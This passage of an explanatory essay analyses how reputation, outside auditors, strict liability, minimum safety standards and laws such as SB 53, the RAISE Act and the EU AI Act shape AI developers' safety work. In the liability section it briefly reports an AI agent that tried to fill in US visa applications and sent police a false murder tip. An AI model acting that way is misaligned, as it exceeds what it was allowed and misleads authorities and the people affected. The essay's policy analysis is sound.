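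In an experiment reported in Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, an employer offered a wage and a worker chose an effort from 1 to 20. In some versions the employer could add a fine or bonus, which could enforce an effort of at most 12. Workers who had experienced these incentives made less voluntary effort even after the incentives were removed, and the effect was largest when the same employer and worker stayed paired. Voluntary effort fell mostly because employers offered lower wages, not because workers responded less to generous ones. Customers might similarly pay a smaller premium for an AI developer they trust once a law guarantees some of the testing.

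These results suggest that a formal rule is most dangerous where unwritten promises already work well. A rule has little to undermine when the work guards only against catastrophe, because reputation gives our developer an incentive of just $17 million to do that work.

### Restaurant grades

Disclosure rules rely on customers to punish poor quality. Jin and Leslie studied one example, Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Some cities in the county required restaurants to display their grades and others left it voluntary, and they decided this at different times, which allowed comparisons. Hygiene scores rose, and restaurants' revenue began to depend on them. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

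Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the health result disappeared with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so admissions would have fallen anyway. The same method also showed similar improvements in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

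The rise in scores is ambiguous too. Many restaurants now scored at or just above 90, the minimum for an A, so some inspectors may have rounded up. The grades made customers respond to hygiene, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill is weak. If AI developers received public safety grades, their scores could also rise without safety improving, and this would be harder to detect because nobody can count the catastrophes that didn't happen.

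### Who audits AI developers?

An auditor can examine a developer's safety work directly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts verify developers' safety claims with access to confidential information, such as training processes, staff interviews and records of how a company divides its computing power. An auditor with those records could have checked whether OpenAI gave its alignment team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised.

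Audits could help most with the $300 million of work that guards only against catastrophe. If an auditor had a 16 percent chance each year of catching our developer neglecting this work, and all customers left when it was caught, the developer would keep doing the work. But customers would have to care about testing that mostly protects other people.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing auditing practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels weren't yet feasible. Developers could still strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether it was published. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing,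 but they also describe its current weaknesses frankly.

Outside evaluators' access improved in the fall. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, as Dobler (2026) reported in *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene Haus*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but noted that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

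The level of access matters because trouble can start long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Even with access, auditors may struggle to keep up, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

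Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). This follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, but companies have reason to expect the government to restrict their releases if they don't cooperate. It therefore works much like a relational contract in which the government is the partner that can punish a breach.

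### Auditors want repeat business too

An auditor that depends on a developer for next year's work is tempted to go easy on it. Suppose an audit firm earns $10 million a year in profit from our developer and $40 million from other clients. An honest report of neglect would lose it the developer's account, and a soft report would lose it every client if exposed. At δ = 0.9, the honest report costs the firm $90 million of future profit for certain, while the soft one puts $450 million at risk. The firm will write the soft report if the chance of exposure is below 20 percent, which it probably is when the neglect might never cause a visible accident.

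*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

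Nobody has made such a change for AI. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has long had a policy of not taking payment from developers for its evaluations, but an evaluator that works for free still needs the developer to give it access again. Accenture also has a business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. The partnership is a small part of Accenture's business, which has about $70 billion in yearly revenue, so Accenture doesn't depend on it, though the staff who run it may.

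Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. Independence from developers may not be enough to earn public trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI.

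### Making developers pay for the harm

Customers have little reason to punish a developer for harming strangers, but a court can make the developer compensate those strangers. Under ordinary negligence law, victims usually have to prove that the developer was careless, and courts can't easily verify hidden effort. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes a rule that makes a company responsible for the harm it causes regardless of negligence or intent, much like the rule for tiger owners in many places. Strict liability avoids the problem of verifying effort because a court has to establish only the harm and its cause. The developer, which knows most about its own testing, then decides how much testing is worthwhile.

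Strict liability gained support in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open models and might push AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. The last two drawbacks are plausible, because a developer that must pay for harm others cause with its model will want to control how they use it, and it can't do that with a model anyone can download.

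Strict liability is also weakest against the largest disasters. In our example, skipping the $300 million of work to prevent a catastrophe raises the yearly chance of one by 0.9 percentage points. The threat of a lawsuit would make that work worthwhile only if the developer expected to pay at least $37 billion after a catastrophe. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't pay that much, so the threat justifies spending at most $162 million on prevention, even if a catastrophe would do a trillion dollars of damage.

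The richest developers could pay far more in damages than the others, and a law could require the others to carry insurance, but no insurer could cover a trillion dollars. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe leaves them unable to pay.

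Victims also have to prove which developer caused the harm. This may be hard if an attacker used several companies' models or an altered copy of a downloaded one. If victims could trace a catastrophe to our developer only one time in four, the payment needed for deterrence would rise from $37 billion to $148 billion.

Liability can replace reputation as well as support it. An insurance company that expects a court to make the developer cover its losses has less reason to pay extra for a careful developer, so a good reputation earns the developer less profit. But lawsuits can force a developer to hand over internal documents, and customers may learn more about its testing from those than from years of using its models.

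### Why a weak standard can backfire

A government could instead set a minimum level of safety, but the result depends on who has to meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general model and a second company that adapts it, for example to summarize doctors' notes. The developer invests in safety first, the second company adds to it, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety.

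In the simplest version, revenue equals the safety level and each company's cost is the square of what it contributes. If the developer and a second company split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Suppose a regulator then requires the second company to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can contribute nothing, because the second company will supply the full 0.49 and still make a tiny profit. Total safety falls to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.25.

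Without the rule, this trick would fail, because the second company would still add only 0.25 and the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. The rule lowers safety because it guarantees that another company will make up the difference. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard backfires.

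Requiring both companies to contribute can make everyone better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise from 0.19 to 0.25. Each would have preferred to invest more if it could have relied on the other to do so too. Laufer's Fast Company Middle East article, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, compares the weak rule to one that requires restaurants to inspect all their ingredients but places no requirements on their suppliers. Laufer also stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

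The model assumes that a regulator can tell whether each company has met its minimum. This is a large assumption for developers of general-purpose AI, whose most important safety work may be the hardest to check.

### What three laws make verifiable

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all place duties on the developers of the most capable models, which avoids the mistake of regulating only the companies that adapt those models.

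| Law | What officials can check | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Whether a large developer published a safety framework, followed it and reported critical incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
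| EU AI Act, with fines for these developers since August 2026 | Whether the developer tested its riskiest models, reduced serious risks, secured the models and reported serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state fines are tiny next to the $400 million our developer could save by skimping on safety. These laws probably do more by giving customers and the press information they can use than by imposing fines. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and employees are the people most likely to know about hidden skimping. But the European fine could reach $1.2 billion for a developer with $40 billion in revenue. That would deter skimping worth $400 million if the chance of paying the fine were above one in three.

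SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable. This turns some voluntary promises into verifiable ones, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less or to use wording too vague for a court to enforce. Neither state law requires an outside audit. The European Commission has more power to investigate, because it can demand documents and test a model directly, but even it would struggle to tell how hard a developer had looked for problems.

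### When developers ask for rules

Some people inside the industry want stronger enforcement than these laws provide. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block risky training and would include a longer version of the waiting period that Anthropic is trying.

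Laufer and colleagues' result helps explain why a company might ask for rules that bind it. A developer may be willing to slow down if its rivals do too, but none can credibly promise to slow down. A law that bound all of them would solve that problem and keep less careful rivals from taking a careful developer's rent.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios, meaning that established companies would use the law to protect themselves. Reputation theory partly supports this objection. Rules that keep out new competitors preserve the extra profits that give a trusted developer a reason to be careful, so they could both improve safety and enrich the companies that asked for them, as Kranton argued about medieval guilds.

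Amodei's proposals differ in how much they risk shielding leading companies from competition. The waiting period would mainly hold back whichever company was ahead, so it would do little to protect the leaders. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they could keep newcomers out. California dealt with this by limiting SB 53's main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a federal law could do the same.
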